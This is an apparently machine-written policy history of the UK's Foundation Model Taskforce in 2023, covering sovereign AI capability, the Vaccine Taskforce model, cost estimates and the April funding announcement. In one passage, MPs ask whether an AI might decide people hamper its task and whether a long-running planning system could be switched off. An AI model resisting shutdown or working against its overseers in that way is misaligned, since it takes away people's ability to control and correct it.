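# How the UK's Foundation Model Taskforce became the Frontier AI Taskforce in 2023

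## The taskforce in outline and the ideas behind it

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government announced the Foundation Model Taskforce, a small government unit, in March 2023 and gave it an initial £100 million the next month. The press release of 24 April, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt*, gave it the jobs of building "sovereign" British capability in the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, spreading the use of that AI through public services and the economy, and making it safe and reliable. On 7 September it was renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce. Its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, described its mission in the taskforce's first progress report (2023) as building a research team to evaluate risk at the frontier of AI. In November the government turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, which tests AI built by others. The work on public-sector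 use and British capability stayed in the parent department as "policy functions", according to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* (2024).

### Foundation models and the frontier

The American company OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Anyone with a web browser could type in a question and get back fluent prose, a summary or working computer code. ChatGPT ran on a large language model, a program that has learned from an enormous body of text to predict what comes next. The developer trains the model by repeatedly adjusting a network of numerical settings, called weights, to improve its predictions. A later round of training on narrower material, called fine-tuning, fits the model to a purpose such as conversation. Developers do not write the answers themselves, and they often cannot trace how a question led to a particular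 reply.

Foundation models are AI models trained on very large amounts of data and adaptable to many tasks. Large language models are the best-known example. Their role as a foundation matters politically because one developer pays for the expensive training, and everyone else, from a hospital to a start-up, builds on the result and depends on whoever controls it. The AI Council, a panel of outside experts that advised the British government, was already asking for rapid action on foundation models in December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release.

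Frontier AI is a narrower and less stable category than foundation models. In October 2023 GO-Science, the government's science office, used the official definition: highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". Foundation models are a kind of technology, but a model counts as frontier AI only until better ones appear. A taskforce concerned with foundation models might spend its time on a modest one that summarises patients' notes, while one concerned with frontier AI has to look at the latest models from the handful of leading companies, most of them American.

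Compute, meaning the chips, machines and running time needed to train and use AI models, keeps that handful small. Hogarth told peers in September 2023 that the computing that goes into a single model had grown by a factor of 100 million in a decade, and that he thought a further factor of a million was possible in the next (Communications and Digital Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). At the same hearing, Ben Brooks of Stability AI, a company based in Britain, said that training and developing GPT-4, then among the strongest models, had cost something like $100 million.

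An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do and what harm it could cause or assist. Testers may give the model a standard set of questions, or specialists may try to get something dangerous out of it, such as help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. In 2023 the companies mostly tested their own models. OpenAI published a summary of its safety tests alongside GPT-4. Hogarth called this an earnest effort, but he did not want the state to rely on companies "marking their own homework". Brooks thought the available methods were very underdeveloped. An evaluator needs access to the model, people who know how to probe it, and some compute, but does not need to own the model. A country that controls no frontier developer can therefore still evaluate models, at a small part of the cost of building a rival, provided the companies give its testers access.

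### Four meanings of sovereign capability

Ministers put the word "sovereign" in inverted commas in April 2023 and did not define it. It generally refers to a state's ability to build, run or control the AI it depends on without relying wholly on foreign firms, a description broad enough to cover at least four different projects.

The most ambitious option is a national model, which a public body trains from scratch on data it chooses. The state then holds the weights and sets the safety rules. Epoch, a research group, estimated for the Lords committee that the infrastructure for a large language model would cost $300–600 million to build and maintain, while renting enough cloud computing to train one might cost $40–100 million. The taskforce's £100 million was worth about $125 million at the time, so it would have covered a rented training run and little else. The committee advised against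 the attempt anyway, because it thought government was poorly suited to that sort of high-tech research. States can do it, however. Brooks told the committee that the government of Abu Dhabi had just funded the most powerful openly available language model, which rivalled GPT-3.5, a model behind ChatGPT. A state with its own model would still depend on foreign companies for chips, since the American firm Nvidia designs most of the processors for this work and a Taiwanese company manufactures them. It would also have to keep paying for new models to keep up with American developers.

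Commissioning shifts the research risk to a company. The government writes the specification, an outside developer trains the model, and the government runs it under licence on secure machines in Britain. Departments could then fine-tune smaller versions on the country's health, statistical or geospatial data. The committee thought this route might work best, though it acknowledged some risk. The know-how stays with the developer, so the government cannot improve or replace the model by itself. If the developer is foreign, a company abroad decides whether to supply a successor.

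The government could instead license a finished commercial model and run it on British machines. That is quick and cheap, and sensitive data need not leave the country. But the foreign supplier still decides what goes into the training, how the safeguards work and when a new version comes, and the committee considered buying off the shelf too risky for those reasons among others. A supplier cannot easily switch off a copy in a British data centre, but it can quickly withdraw a model that users reach over the internet. *The new AI taskforce should have one mission*, by Coleman and Lawrence, describes how President Trump put export controls on two models of the American company Anthropic in June 2026, the company withdrew access, and British users went without for three weeks. The paper uses the episode to argue for a more ambitious British policy. The episode is good evidence about hosted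 models but much weaker evidence about copies that a customer already holds.

The fourth meaning concerns computing hardware rather than models. In March 2023 the government promised about £900 million for an "exascale" supercomputer (one that performs at least a billion billion calculations a second) and for the AI Research Resource, a set of publicly funded computing facilities for AI research. Publicly owned computers let British researchers train and test models without depending on a cloud company for capacity. But the chips are still foreign, and so are the leading models, unless someone in Britain uses the machines to build one. Data centres in the UK can also be foreign-owned, as Microsoft's are. The committee pointed out that Microsoft alone was investing £2.5 billion over three years in UK data centres, far more than the public programme.

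A government could pursue several of these options at once, and the first requires compute. Only a national training programme would have left the state, once the money ran out, with its own staff who knew how to make the next model, but it was also the option that £100 million could least sustain.

### The Vaccine Taskforce as a model

Ministers modelled the organisation of the new body on the Vaccine Taskforce, the unit that bought Britain's Covid-19 vaccines in 2020. They promised it "the same agility and delegated authority" in the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* (June 2023). *Mission Possible* (2023) records that the government had already adopted the Vaccine Taskforce model in 2022 for programmes on cancer, obesity, mental health and addiction.

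Sir Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, set up the original Vaccine Taskforce inside the business department in April 2020. A month later Boris Johnson appointed Kate Bingham, a venture capitalist, to chair it. She reported directly to Johnson, as the end-of-year report of the UK Vaccine Taskforce (2020) explains, and brought in people from industry to work beside civil servants. Rishi Sunak, then Chancellor, had supported appointing someone from outside. Katy Balls reported in the *Spectator* in February 2021 that Sunak, as a former investor, believed in a hawkish approach to contracts even at high risk. His support may be one reason the government adopted the same model so readily in 2023, when he was Prime Minister.

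Bingham's team did not know which vaccine would work, so it bought several. The UK government's *A review of the Vaccine Taskforce* describes how the team chose from about 200 candidates worldwide. A due diligence team of clinicians, scientists and industry experts ruled out those with no realistic chance of entering clinical trials in 2020, then compared the rest across different technologies. The taskforce negotiated a separate deal for each vaccine it wanted, and by mid-November 2020 it had agreed terms for seven. It estimated in its business case that any single candidate had a 5 to 10 per cent chance of proving safe and effective. If the seven had been independent, the chance of at least one success would have been about 30 per cent (1 − 0.95⁷) on the pessimistic figure and about 52 per cent (1 − 0.9⁷) on the optimistic one. The Treasury agreed £5.2 billion for the programme, 52 times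 the AI taskforce's initial funding.

The term "delegated authority" overstated the power of Bingham's taskforce, which made recommendations to a panel of four ministers who took every key spending decision. It did have a ring-fenced budget and a fast, dedicated route to those ministers, and Sir Richard Sykes, who reviewed its work, wrote that the results were inconceivable without this. Hogarth's unit had less than that, as its spending went through the same Treasury controls as the rest of its department's, according to the Frontier AI Taskforce, and the department's top official remained answerable for the money.

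The government easily copied the Vaccine Taskforce's outside chair and line to Downing Street, but copying its portfolio approach was harder. Buying seven vaccines made sense because everyone agreed what a vaccine was for, trials would show which ones worked, and a single success would serve the whole population. The stakes were also high enough to justify failures. The UK Vaccine Taskforce put the cost of the pandemic at £20.8 billion of output a month, so the whole £5.2 billion came to about a week's losses. Diplomat Magazine's *Westminster Reflections* raises this as a general doubt about borrowing the model, since few other government programmes promise such large benefits from so small a chance of success.

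A buyer of foundation models in 2023 had none of these advantages. Nobody had settled what the public sector wanted a model to do, no regulator certified that one worked, and a model worth buying in the spring might look dated by Christmas. Coleman and Lawrence's list of what made the vaccine effort succeed begins with clear, measurable aims, such as doses delivered by a set date. The aim of "sovereign capability" had no comparable measure.

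One part of the vaccine method, the work before the purchase, does carry over without an agreed product. The due diligence team consisted of specialists who judged what other people had made. A government that cannot decide which AI to buy can still hire such people, and evaluating frontier models is similar work. Hannah Keenan of the Institute for Government, a think tank, observes in *A collaborative taskforce can help a government deliver its priorities* that "taskforce" has no formal definition and confers no powers, and that its value depends on how well its set-up fits the problem. On that view, the vaccine label settled how Hogarth's team would work (fast, with outsiders, close to the Prime Minister) but did little to settle what it would work on.

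### The department and the White Paper

The taskforce sat in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which Sunak had created in February 2023 to bring science, digital policy and AI under one minister. When Hogarth arrived in June, just one of the policy department's roughly 1,500 civil servants was a frontier AI researcher, according to the Frontier AI Taskforce. At the end of October, Hogarth (2023) announced in his second progress report that the research team had tripled in capacity, and by May 2024 the AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) counted more than 30 technical researchers. Prime Minister Andy Burnham dissolved DSIT in July 2026 and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, as Verdict's *The fall of DSIT* reports.

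In its second month DSIT published a White Paper, a formal statement of policy, under the title *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. It proposed no new AI regulator and, to begin with, no new law. Existing regulators, such as those for medicines, finance, communications and data protection, were to apply five principles within their own fields:

- safety, security and robustness
- appropriate transparency and explainability
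- fairness
- accountability and governance
- contestability and redress, so that people can challenge a harmful decision

The White Paper's scheme regulates AI by use, so a bank's lending software falls to the financial regulator and a diagnostic tool to the medicines regulator, each of which knows its field. Foundation models fit this scheme badly because the same model may underlie both products, as well as many others in fields with effectively no regulator. If the model itself has a fault, such as helping users carry out cyberattacks, the fault belongs to no particular sector. The scheme therefore left no one clearly responsible for the technical job of finding out what the largest models could do before they were put to use. Ministers had launched the taskforce for other reasons as well, but this job was open when its chair arrived.

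| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2022 | The AI Council calls for rapid government action on foundation models |
| February 2023 | Sunak creates DSIT; Tony Blair and William Hague, in a joint report, argue for a domestic AI capability |
| March 2023 | The government announces the taskforce in its Integrated Review Refresh, a foreign and security policy paper; the Budget provides about £900 million for compute; DSIT publishes the White Paper |
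| 24 April 2023 | The UK government commits an initial £100 million to the Foundation Model Taskforce |
| 18 June 2023 | The UK government names Ian Hogarth as chair |
| 7 September 2023 | The Frontier AI Taskforce takes its new name and publishes its first progress report |
| 30 October 2023 | Hogarth publishes the second progress report |
| 1–2 November 2023 | Britain hosts the AI Safety Summit; the government confirms that the taskforce will become the AI Safety Institute |
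| November 2023 | The government promises a further £500 million for compute |
| 2 February 2024 | The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes its report on large language models |
| May 2024 | The AI Safety Institute publishes its fourth progress report |
| July 2024 | Labour wins the general election and Keir Starmer replaces Sunak |
| January 2025 | Starmer launches the AI Opportunities Action Plan |
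| February 2025 | The government renames the institute the AI Security Institute |

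## The proposals for a British language model, December 2022 to April 2023

In December 2022, ministers received a three-page memo from the AI Council, *The UK Large Language Models opportunity* (2022), that made the case for a British language model. A draft of the memo is public. The Council used GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, as its example of a successful system and did not mention ChatGPT, which was then only weeks old.

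The Council asked the government to build "national and sovereign capability" in large language models. Without it, the Council said, Britain risked "handing the keys to a strategically significant technology to overseas companies", and the gap would widen. The Council thought many small groups could make progress with other AI methods, but a language model needed money, computers and experts in one place. Nobody in Britain had all three. Start-ups lacked the long-term capital of their American rivals, and academics lacked the computing power of the technology companies.

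This would leave the public, private and security sectors vulnerable, though the Council gave details mainly about security. It said hostile states were probably already using language models to spread disinformation and to engage British and allied personnel in chat rooms. Within two to five years, attackers might use models to scan software for weaknesses and immediately write code to exploit them, or to unmask undercover agents by analysing everything ever written on the web. The Council also ruled out relying on free, open models because it expected them to develop much more slowly than the best commercial systems or an adversary's.

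It asked for work on four fronts:

- the public sector should become an early and sophisticated customer for existing models
- public purchasing should build up British companies and draw in private investment
- Britain should lead a discussion with its allies about governing and regulating the technology
- universities, companies, government, the Alan Turing Institute (the national institute for data science and AI) and ARIA (a state agency for high-risk research) should work together on the next generation of models

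The Council's closing recommendation was milder than the opening. It asked the government to examine the options for a national capability, set out the risks of doing nothing and write a plan. The Council clearly had a national model in mind, since it said that investing in "a national and sovereign LLM" would leave Britain less vulnerable if the technology moved quickly, but it did not specify the model's size, who would build it or what it would cost. Its most concrete proposal was for procurement programmes designed around the needs of public services, defence and security, which the government would develop with specialist AI companies that were "British founded, headquartered and owned".

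### Two proposals on 22 February 2023

Two months later Blair and Hague (2023), a former Labour Prime Minister and a former Conservative leader, made a bolder proposal in *A New National Purpose*. They expected systems like ChatGPT to underlie the whole economy before long, and thought that depending entirely on outside providers would put national security and competitiveness at risk. They wanted the government to buy sovereign systems from a consortium of British AI firms for use throughout the public services. They also wanted the state to start its own elite research laboratory, modelled on OpenAI and on DeepMind, the London company that Google bought in 2014. That would give the public sector both expertise and ownership.

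Blair and Hague also wanted the government to reserve part of its supercomputing capacity for training these models. Departments would bid for time on the machines, and an expert board convened by Downing Street and the Cabinet Office would judge the bids. Blair and Hague thought there might be only a few months to act. They did not say how much the consortium or the laboratory would cost, although they noted that private developers were spending billions of dollars on such systems.

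On the day the report came out, MPs heard a looser version of the idea from Adrian Joseph, BT's chief data and AI officer and a member of the AI Council. He told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee that the Council had written to the government to urge "a national investment in LLMs", according to the official transcript, *Governance of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023). He feared that Britain would fall behind the large American companies and possibly China, and his one request to ministers was to let British companies and sovereign capability develop.

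Joseph's evidence became known as the call for a "BritGPT", but nobody used that word at the hearing. Tech Monitor, a trade publication, used it later, in an article on the new taskforce, for the model it said Joseph wanted. On the day of the hearing, Morrison had already reported in *Could the UK build a national large language AI model* that Joseph wanted Britain to develop its own model. That is a fair guess, but it is narrower than his request for a "national investment", which could equally have meant grants to start-ups or contracts with them.

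Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton who also sat on the Council, was clearer about the purpose and more modest about the scale. She told the MPs that Britain was not going to compete with Google and Microsoft but needed a sovereign capability for work such as analysing NHS records. She said that ChatGPT had learned from the whole internet, including its errors, and that a model trained on health data people could trust would be very powerful. She did not want Britain to rely on foreign technology for it. She asked for the government's backing, though "not in terms of money—the money is out there", and did not specify whose money she meant.

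Sir Nigel Shadbolt of Oxford University, who gave evidence in the same session, had another reason for wanting sovereign capability. He said university researchers must be able to "kick the tyres on these systems just as hard" as researchers inside the companies, and he pointed to the extraordinary testing of aircraft software. Testing by universities would require compute and access to models, but not necessarily a national model.

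### The April briefing and the proving ground

Aviation also gave the AI Council the idea for the most original part of its second paper, the AI Council's *The UK foundation models opportunity* (2023). A subgroup under Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning professor at Cambridge, wrote it in April, after the government had announced the taskforce, and offered it as help in refining the new body's scope. Where the memo had asked for "national and sovereign" capability, the subgroup now wrote of "national capability" and divided it into seven functions:

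- rigorous testing of what models can and cannot do
- responsible practice in developing them
- growth of British companies
- adoption in areas of social need
- open research
- international collaboration
- access to the most advanced AI for national security

The government could obtain these by owning the technology, getting access to it through private partners or working with allies. The subgroup took this scheme from the government's 2021 review of foreign and security policy, and reserved direct public investment for areas of critical need. The scheme still allowed for a state-owned model, but that was no longer the obvious goal.

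In an annex, the subgroup proposed an "AI proving ground" modelled on America's National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA). The United States set up NACA in 1915 for fear of losing its early lead in aviation to the European powers then at war. By the Second World War, the committee's laboratory at Langley Field in Virginia tested each new aircraft in wind tunnels and in flight before it went into service. NACA left the building of aircraft to manufacturers, but its engineers worked with them on faults that pilots discovered later.

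The British version would likewise test AI that private companies had built, whether on their own initiative or on commission. Its scientists would work with engineers from industry and government on problems that arose in applying models to national priorities. The subgroup asked for "substantial resource" but did not specify an amount.

The proposed proving ground was very different from the laboratory that Blair and Hague wanted, and closer to what the taskforce became. But it was meant to find out whether a model worked for a given job and help to make it work, while Ian Hogarth's team would look for dangers in the most advanced models. The comparison with NACA is also imperfect. NACA worked with American manufacturers on the research behind the wing of the P-51 Mustang fighter and the first aircraft to break the sound barrier in level flight, whereas a British proving ground would have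 tested mostly foreign models, whose makers had no obligation to hand them over or to fix what the testers found.

### The argument, step by step

The advocates disagreed about the institution, but they shared an argument that runs roughly like this:

1. It is dangerous to depend on foreign companies for language models.
2. A domestic model would reduce the dependence.
3. Britain could build one.
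4. The state should pay for it.

Hugh Milward of Microsoft, who was on the same panel as Joseph, questioned whether dependence was so dangerous. He told MPs that if Britain regulates how people use AI inside the country, it can worry less about where the AI comes from. The argument suited Microsoft, which had just put billions of dollars into OpenAI, but it is a good one for harms that a regulator can see, such as a biased recruitment tool. But a law on use cannot make a foreign company keep selling its model or show British researchers how the model works. Michael Wooldridge of the Turing Institute told Tech Monitor that public bodies and researchers often had to sign non-disclosure agreements to get access. The withdrawal of two Anthropic models from British users in June 2026 was the sort of interruption the advocates had reason to fear. Foreign control is a serious problem for intelligence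 work and hospital records, but a minor one for a tool that drafts routine letters, since a department could change supplier.

A domestic model might not reduce Britain's dependence on foreign companies by much. In *A sovereign AI capability for the UK* (July 2023), Wooldridge and his Turing colleague Mark Girolami pointed out that Britain could not make suitable chips, so it could not fully control the supply chain. They also asked what would stop a foreign buyer from acquiring a British company once its AI succeeded. Blair and Hague listed DeepMind and InstaDeep, a London-based firm that Germany's BioNTech had just bought for £562 million, among the promising start-ups that had passed into foreign ownership. The AI Council's preference for British-owned contractors would not prevent such sales, because it considers ownership only at the time of the contract.

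Advocates can reply that dependence comes in degrees. A country can keep using chips it has bought after a dispute with the seller. It can also keep a model in public ownership, roughly as Girolami and Wooldridge suggested and as the Blair–Hague laboratory would have done. That seems right, but a sovereign model gives no protection if civil servants find it worse than the American one and use that instead.

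Girolami and Wooldridge thought that a British equivalent of ChatGPT would need about 100 highly paid researchers and developers, who would take a year to hire at best and more realistically two or three. Computers would take 6 to 18 months to arrive even with unlimited money, and the team would need one or two years to assemble data it could trust. Training would then take months, and the first attempt might fail. Even if some of this happened in parallel, they expected a first model to take at least 18 months, and probably much longer. They also judged that British-owned companies had no experience of building foundation models. Blair and Hague were more hopeful about London's Stability AI, although they knew it mainly for making images. The Stack reported that Lord Tarassenko, responding in 2024 to the House of Lords inquiry into language models, called competing with the American companies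 on the largest models "pointless" because of the cost, and preferred to back British companies developing trustworthy AI.

Hall gave the usual reply, that Britain did not have to match GPT-4 because a smaller model trained on good data could serve the NHS perfectly well. I think this conflicts with the AI Council's security case, which needed a "cutting edge" model. The Council rejected open models because they would lag behind an adversary's, and a modest national model would lag too. The advocates switched between the two kinds of model without saying so, although Britain could probably have built one for the health service but probably not, on any budget under discussion, one that would answer the threats in the memo.

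The case for public money was that British start-ups could not raise long-term capital on American terms, and no foreign company had much reason to build a model around British public services. The AI Council promised "returns to the taxpayer" from buying British, but did not estimate them. The obvious objection is that the state could license a finished model for much less and spend the difference on something else.

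The best reply is that a national model would be a form of insurance, which may be worth having even if the country never needs to use it. But ministers could not judge whether it was worth having without knowing the cost, and none of the proposals included an estimate. Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, later accepted in evidence to the UK Parliament that a sovereign model had advantages "in principle", but said the government would wait for evidence on whether to have one or use other people's.

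### What £100 million would have bought

The best public figures are the estimates Epoch gave the Lords inquiry, though they came after the decision. The AI Council's April subgroup quoted a much lower range for the cost of training GPT-3. The table compares all these figures with the taskforce's £100 million, at the 2023 rate of about $1.25 to the pound.

| What the money buys | Estimate in dollars | In pounds | What £100 million covers |
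|---|---|---|---|
| Building and maintaining the infrastructure (Epoch) | $300–600 million | £240–480 million | 21–42 per cent of it |
| Renting compute for one training run (Epoch) | $40–100 million | £32–80 million | one to three runs |
| Training GPT-3 (AI Council) | $5–12 million | £4–10 million | ten to 25 runs |

On these figures, the taskforce could not have afforded to build its own facilities, but it could have rented the computing power for a training run and had £20–68 million left over, or trained a model like GPT-3 many times. GPT-3 was already less capable than the systems that had caused the excitement, so the bottom row mostly shows how quickly the cost of keeping up had risen.

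The comparison leaves out several costs, and staff costs are the easiest to add. If each of the 100 people in Girolami and Wooldridge's team cost £200,000 a year with overheads (an assumption, and perhaps a low one for this team), they would cost £30 million over 18 months. Staff and one rented run would then cost £62–110 million. A second run, if the first failed, would raise the total to £94–190 million. These totals exclude collecting and cleaning data, testing, and the computers needed to answer users' questions once the model is running.

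The model would also fall behind newer ones. Epoch AI later estimated the training costs of 45 models that had been among the largest of their day, and found that costs at the frontier grew by a factor of 2.4 a year, or about 3.7 over 18 months (2.4 to the power 1.5). If Epoch's range for a rented run describes a strong model in 2023, an equally competitive model at the end of an 18-month project would have cost about £119–297 million to train. Even the low end of that range is more than the whole fund. This calculation is rough, because the 2.4 figure covers hardware and energy rather than cloud rental. It also applies only to a country that wants to stay near the frontier, since a model for a task such as summarising patients' notes could stay in use for years.

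Girolami and Wooldridge came to the same conclusion but did not publish a cost breakdown. They thought that building from scratch would cost more than £100 million, while commissioning models from a private company would probably fit within that sum. The separate £900 million for compute might have spared the taskforce the cost of infrastructure, but only once the machines had been built.

### How much the proposals said about safety

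In its December memo, the AI Council treated other people having the technology as the main danger. It said in one sentence that a badly designed model might reinforce bias and online abuse, state falsehoods, or leave users thinking they were talking to a person. It spent a full paragraph on hostile states, and proposed as a remedy that Britain have such models too.

Blair and Hague said a little more, describing current AI as an alien form of intelligence that nobody fully understood and complaining that the state lacked the expertise to oversee it democratically. But they argued for sovereign systems as a way to avoid dependence, and mentioned checking AI only as an industry that Britain might lead.

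By April, the AI Council's list of seven functions began with testing, followed by responsible development. The subgroup's concerns included privacy, monopoly, job losses and harm to vulnerable communities, and it told the government to prepare for sudden jumps in what AI could do. It did not discuss the possibility of people losing control of a very capable system.

At the February hearing, the MP Stephen Metcalfe asked what would happen if an AI decided that people were hampering its task. Another MP, Katherine Fletcher, asked whether anyone could switch off a very clever planning algorithm that had been running for a long time. The witnesses had not given these questions much thought. Milward said he did not know what a long-term planning algorithm was. Jen Gennai of Google did not share the worry, because people build and monitor these systems and set their objectives. Joseph suggested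 clearly defining unacceptable risk and keeping a human in the loop. Nobody connected the questions with the sovereign model that Joseph and Hall were asking for, and neither request contained an answer to them.

### Whether ministers listened

The timing makes it plausible that the proposals influenced the government. Ministers had the memo in December and the Blair–Hague report in February, and a taskforce on foundation models followed in March. The funding announcement in April used the word "sovereign" and included aims for public services that the AI Council and Blair and Hague had both put forward.

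The timing also fits explanations other than the proposals' influence. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months, so ministers were unlikely to need a memo to notice it. Sunak commissioned the review that led to the £900 million for compute while he was still Chancellor. Blair and Hague cited the Vaccine Taskforce as an example for government to follow, but Sunak's colleagues had been copying it since 2022.

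The minutes of the AI Council's meeting on 26 April, two days after the £100 million announcement, record that the official then heading the taskforce briefed members on its development and funding (AI Council, 2023). The members offered their support and said they would welcome further engagement. This suggests that the Council was hearing about a decision rather than helping to make it, although brief minutes would not show private conversations earlier in the spring. Most likely, the Council and the Blair–Hague report helped to define the problem as one of national capability, and officials and ministers designed the response.

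The advocates got no commitment to a national model. When Tech Monitor asked Sunak whether the taskforce would build one, he replied that the government was still "trying to figure out what the right thing for us to do is". He said the answer would be a mixture that included looking at building foundation models, access to talent, and research and development, and that he would take the taskforce's advice before deciding.

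## The April 2023 announcement and what it promised

Sunak could leave the question of a national model open because his government had never promised one. Since mid-March, ministers had always publicly described the taskforce as a way to build British capability. They first made safety part of its job in the announcement of 24 April.

### The taskforce in March

The UK government first mentioned the taskforce on 13 March, in the Integrated Review Refresh. The Refresh cited ChatGPT and Google's Bard as evidence of what foundation models could do, and promised a group of experts from government and industry reporting to the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary. Their job was to "advance UK sovereign capability in foundation models" and to advise ministers directly. The passage appears in a chapter on gaining an advantage over competitors, rather than the chapter on the country's vulnerabilities,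 and does not mention safety.

Ministers also asked the taskforce, as one of its first priorities, to present "a clear mission focused on advancing the UK's AI capability" and to rank the options for action and investment. The government had thus decided it wanted more capability before deciding what that meant. In the same chapter, it applied its 2021 scheme of "own, collaborate, access" to AI, so a British-owned model was only one of the options.

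Two days later the Chancellor, Jeremy Hunt, repeated the plan in the Budget. In *Spring Budget 2023*, the industry's trade association, techUK, hoped that the forthcoming White Paper would show how the AI announcements would work in practice. When the White Paper came out on 29 March, the government's press release, *UK unveils world leading approach to innovation*, described the taskforce only as a body "to build the UK's capabilities in foundation models". The Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan (2023), gave it one sentence in her statement to the Commons, saying it would "define and deliver the right interventions and investment" in foundation models so that the country built its capability.

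She dealt with risk elsewhere in the statement, saying that existing regulators would apply the White Paper's five principles and that new central functions in government would monitor how the risks of AI were changing. In March, then, ministers expected regulators to handle safety while the taskforce worked on capability.

Less than four weeks later they gave the taskforce both. According to the government, the Cabinet met in the week before the April announcement and agreed that AI could transform the country, that the public had to stay confident in how people used it, and that regulation should keep people safe without preventing innovation.

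### Capability, adoption and safety

Sunak and Donelan announced the £100 million on the day of Business Connect, a London conference where the Prime Minister was courting about 200 chief executives, as Saker-Clark (2023) reported in *Government pledges £100m investment for AI taskforce*. The audience may partly explain why the press release is mostly about growth. Its promises fall under three aims:

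| Aim | What the government promised | Deadline or measure |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | "Sovereign" national capabilities, global competitiveness, and a leading position in foundation models and their applications | Britain to be a "science and technology superpower by 2030" |
| Adoption | Broad use of foundation models in public services and the economy, with possible benefits such as faster diagnosis, drug discovery and more time for teaching | First pilots in public services within six months |
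| Safety | Work with industry on safety and reliability, and a role for Britain as a "global standard bearer for AI safety" | None |

The UK government cited unnamed research suggesting that broad adoption of these systems could triple a country's rate of productivity growth, and a prediction that adoption would raise global GDP by 7 per cent over a decade. The GDP prediction amounts to about 0.7 per cent a year and did not include an estimate of Britain's share.

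Neither forecast supports spending money on sovereignty. A teacher who plans lessons with an American model saves as much time as one who uses a British model of the same quality. The government promised to build sovereign capabilities "so our public services can benefit" from AI, but did not explain why the services needed sovereign capabilities to benefit. Ministers left out the reasons Wendy Hall and the AI Council had offered, such as the sensitivity of NHS data and the danger of relying on foreign suppliers.

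### What the money was for

The taskforce would invest the £100 million in "foundation model infrastructure and public service procurement" to create opportunities for innovation in Britain. "Infrastructure" could have meant computers, datasets, software for running and testing models, or the models themselves. "Procurement" more clearly meant that public bodies would buy AI, and their orders would help British companies grow, much as the AI Council had asked in December. Ministers earmarked no money for safety research, though the taskforce could have classed testing equipment as infrastructure.

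The government expected the first pilots to start within six months, by 24 October 2023. Apart from the naming of a chair, this was the only promise in the announcement that anyone could check before the end of the year. The schedule was tight for a body that had no leader yet. Officials would have to choose the projects before the chair arrived, or the chair would have only a few months to start them. The government did not specify which services would take part, how many pilots there would be or what would count as success.

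In a written answer of 24 May, *Artificial Intelligence: Research*, Paul Scully, a junior minister at DSIT, told Parliament that the taskforce would develop several specific uses of AI, probably in public services, including healthcare, and in national security (Scully, 2023). Defence and intelligence had been central to the AI Council's memo, but the government's own examples in April had come from hospitals and schools.

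The announcement also promised the taskforce "a crucial role" in ensuring that the roughly £900 million for compute went to strengthening British capability in foundation models. This was nine times the taskforce's own funding, so influence over it could have mattered more than anything the taskforce bought for itself. But ministers did not give the taskforce a vote or a veto over the spending. The Decoder's *BritGPT*, an article on the March Budget, listed weather and climate modelling, industry and defence among the other intended uses of the exascale supercomputer. Giving priority to foundation models would have left less computing time for these.

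### Reports of a British ChatGPT

The government promised in the title of the release to help the UK "build and adopt next generation of safe AI". "UK" here could mean companies or universities working with public money. The body of the release did not commit the government to training a national model, and gave no size, cost or date for one. It described the taskforce's work in looser terms, as "accelerating the UK's capability" and developing "the safe and reliable use" of AI throughout the economy.

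Some reporters left out the word "use". According to Engadget's *The UK will spend £100 million to develop its own 'sovereign' AI*, the taskforce itself would develop AI, and the country aimed to rival models like ChatGPT. In the *Independent*, Saker-Clark wrote that the money was for a taskforce "to develop AI models", and that the department expected "the first pilots of the developed models" within six months. The department had promised pilots but had not mentioned new models for them to test.

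That small addition would have required the taskforce to finish a British model by late October. Girolami and Wooldridge of the Turing Institute thought that building a British equivalent of ChatGPT would take at least 18 months. Any pilot on the government's timetable would almost certainly have had to use an existing model, possibly after fine-tuning it, and most of the strongest models were American.

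Computer Weekly's *UK taskforce set to drive generative AI safety and opportunities* kept closer to the government's wording. It reported the spending on infrastructure and procurement, and did not claim that the taskforce would build a rival to ChatGPT. Tech Monitor said the announcement left unclear whether the money would build publicly owned models or support models that British companies owned and ran, although a picture caption in the same article described the taskforce as taking on "tools like ChatGPT".

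The reports of a national model had some basis. The Decoder had already described the £900 million for compute as a plan to create "BritGPT", or large models suited to the country's culture and needs. Sir Adrian Smith, the director of the Turing Institute, welcomed the April announcement. In UKAuthority's *Government to set up expert AI taskforce*, he expected the taskforce to take forward "sovereign AI capability of the kind supported by the Turing", and the institute had been arguing for a government-backed model as an alternative to the large companies' products. Ministers themselves had used the words "sovereign" and "build", but they had neither promised a national model nor ruled one out. In his answer of 24 May, Scully said the taskforce would invest in opportunities "to support the development of models", which could mean either a state-built model or a grant to a start-up.

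Whether £100 million was enough depends on which of these the government intended. Harry Keen, who ran the London AI start-up Hazy, told EM360Tech (2023) that it was "a small ticket" and that China and the United States were each investing at least 100 times as much. In March, an academic writing in The Conversation (*Spring budget 2023 AI announcements hint at data grab behind the scenes*) had called sovereign capability a laudable aim but perhaps "a stretch" when the largest Silicon Valley companies could pay for the training. These doubts were reasonable if Britain meant to compete with OpenAI, but £100 million would have paid for a lot in a programme that bought existing models and tested them in hospitals and schools.

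### Donelan's claim about safety

Donelan made the strongest statement about safety in the April release. She said that to lead in AI, "the greatest capability we can develop is in the safety and reliability" of the systems. She said this would give the public and businesses the trust they needed to adopt AI confidently and get its full benefits, and that it was "exactly what this taskforce will prioritise".

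If the minister responsible is taken at her word, safety was an aim in its own right from the start, at least equal to the others, because she ranked it above every other capability. Britain would also hardly need to be a global standard bearer for AI safety just to get its own hospitals to use AI. On 10 May, in another written answer, *Artificial Intelligence: Regulation*, Scully (2023) gave the £100 million three purposes: to build foundation model capability, to ensure capabilities for key uses, and to ensure British leadership in safety and reliability. If those were the aims from the start, the taskforce later dropped the first two and kept safety.

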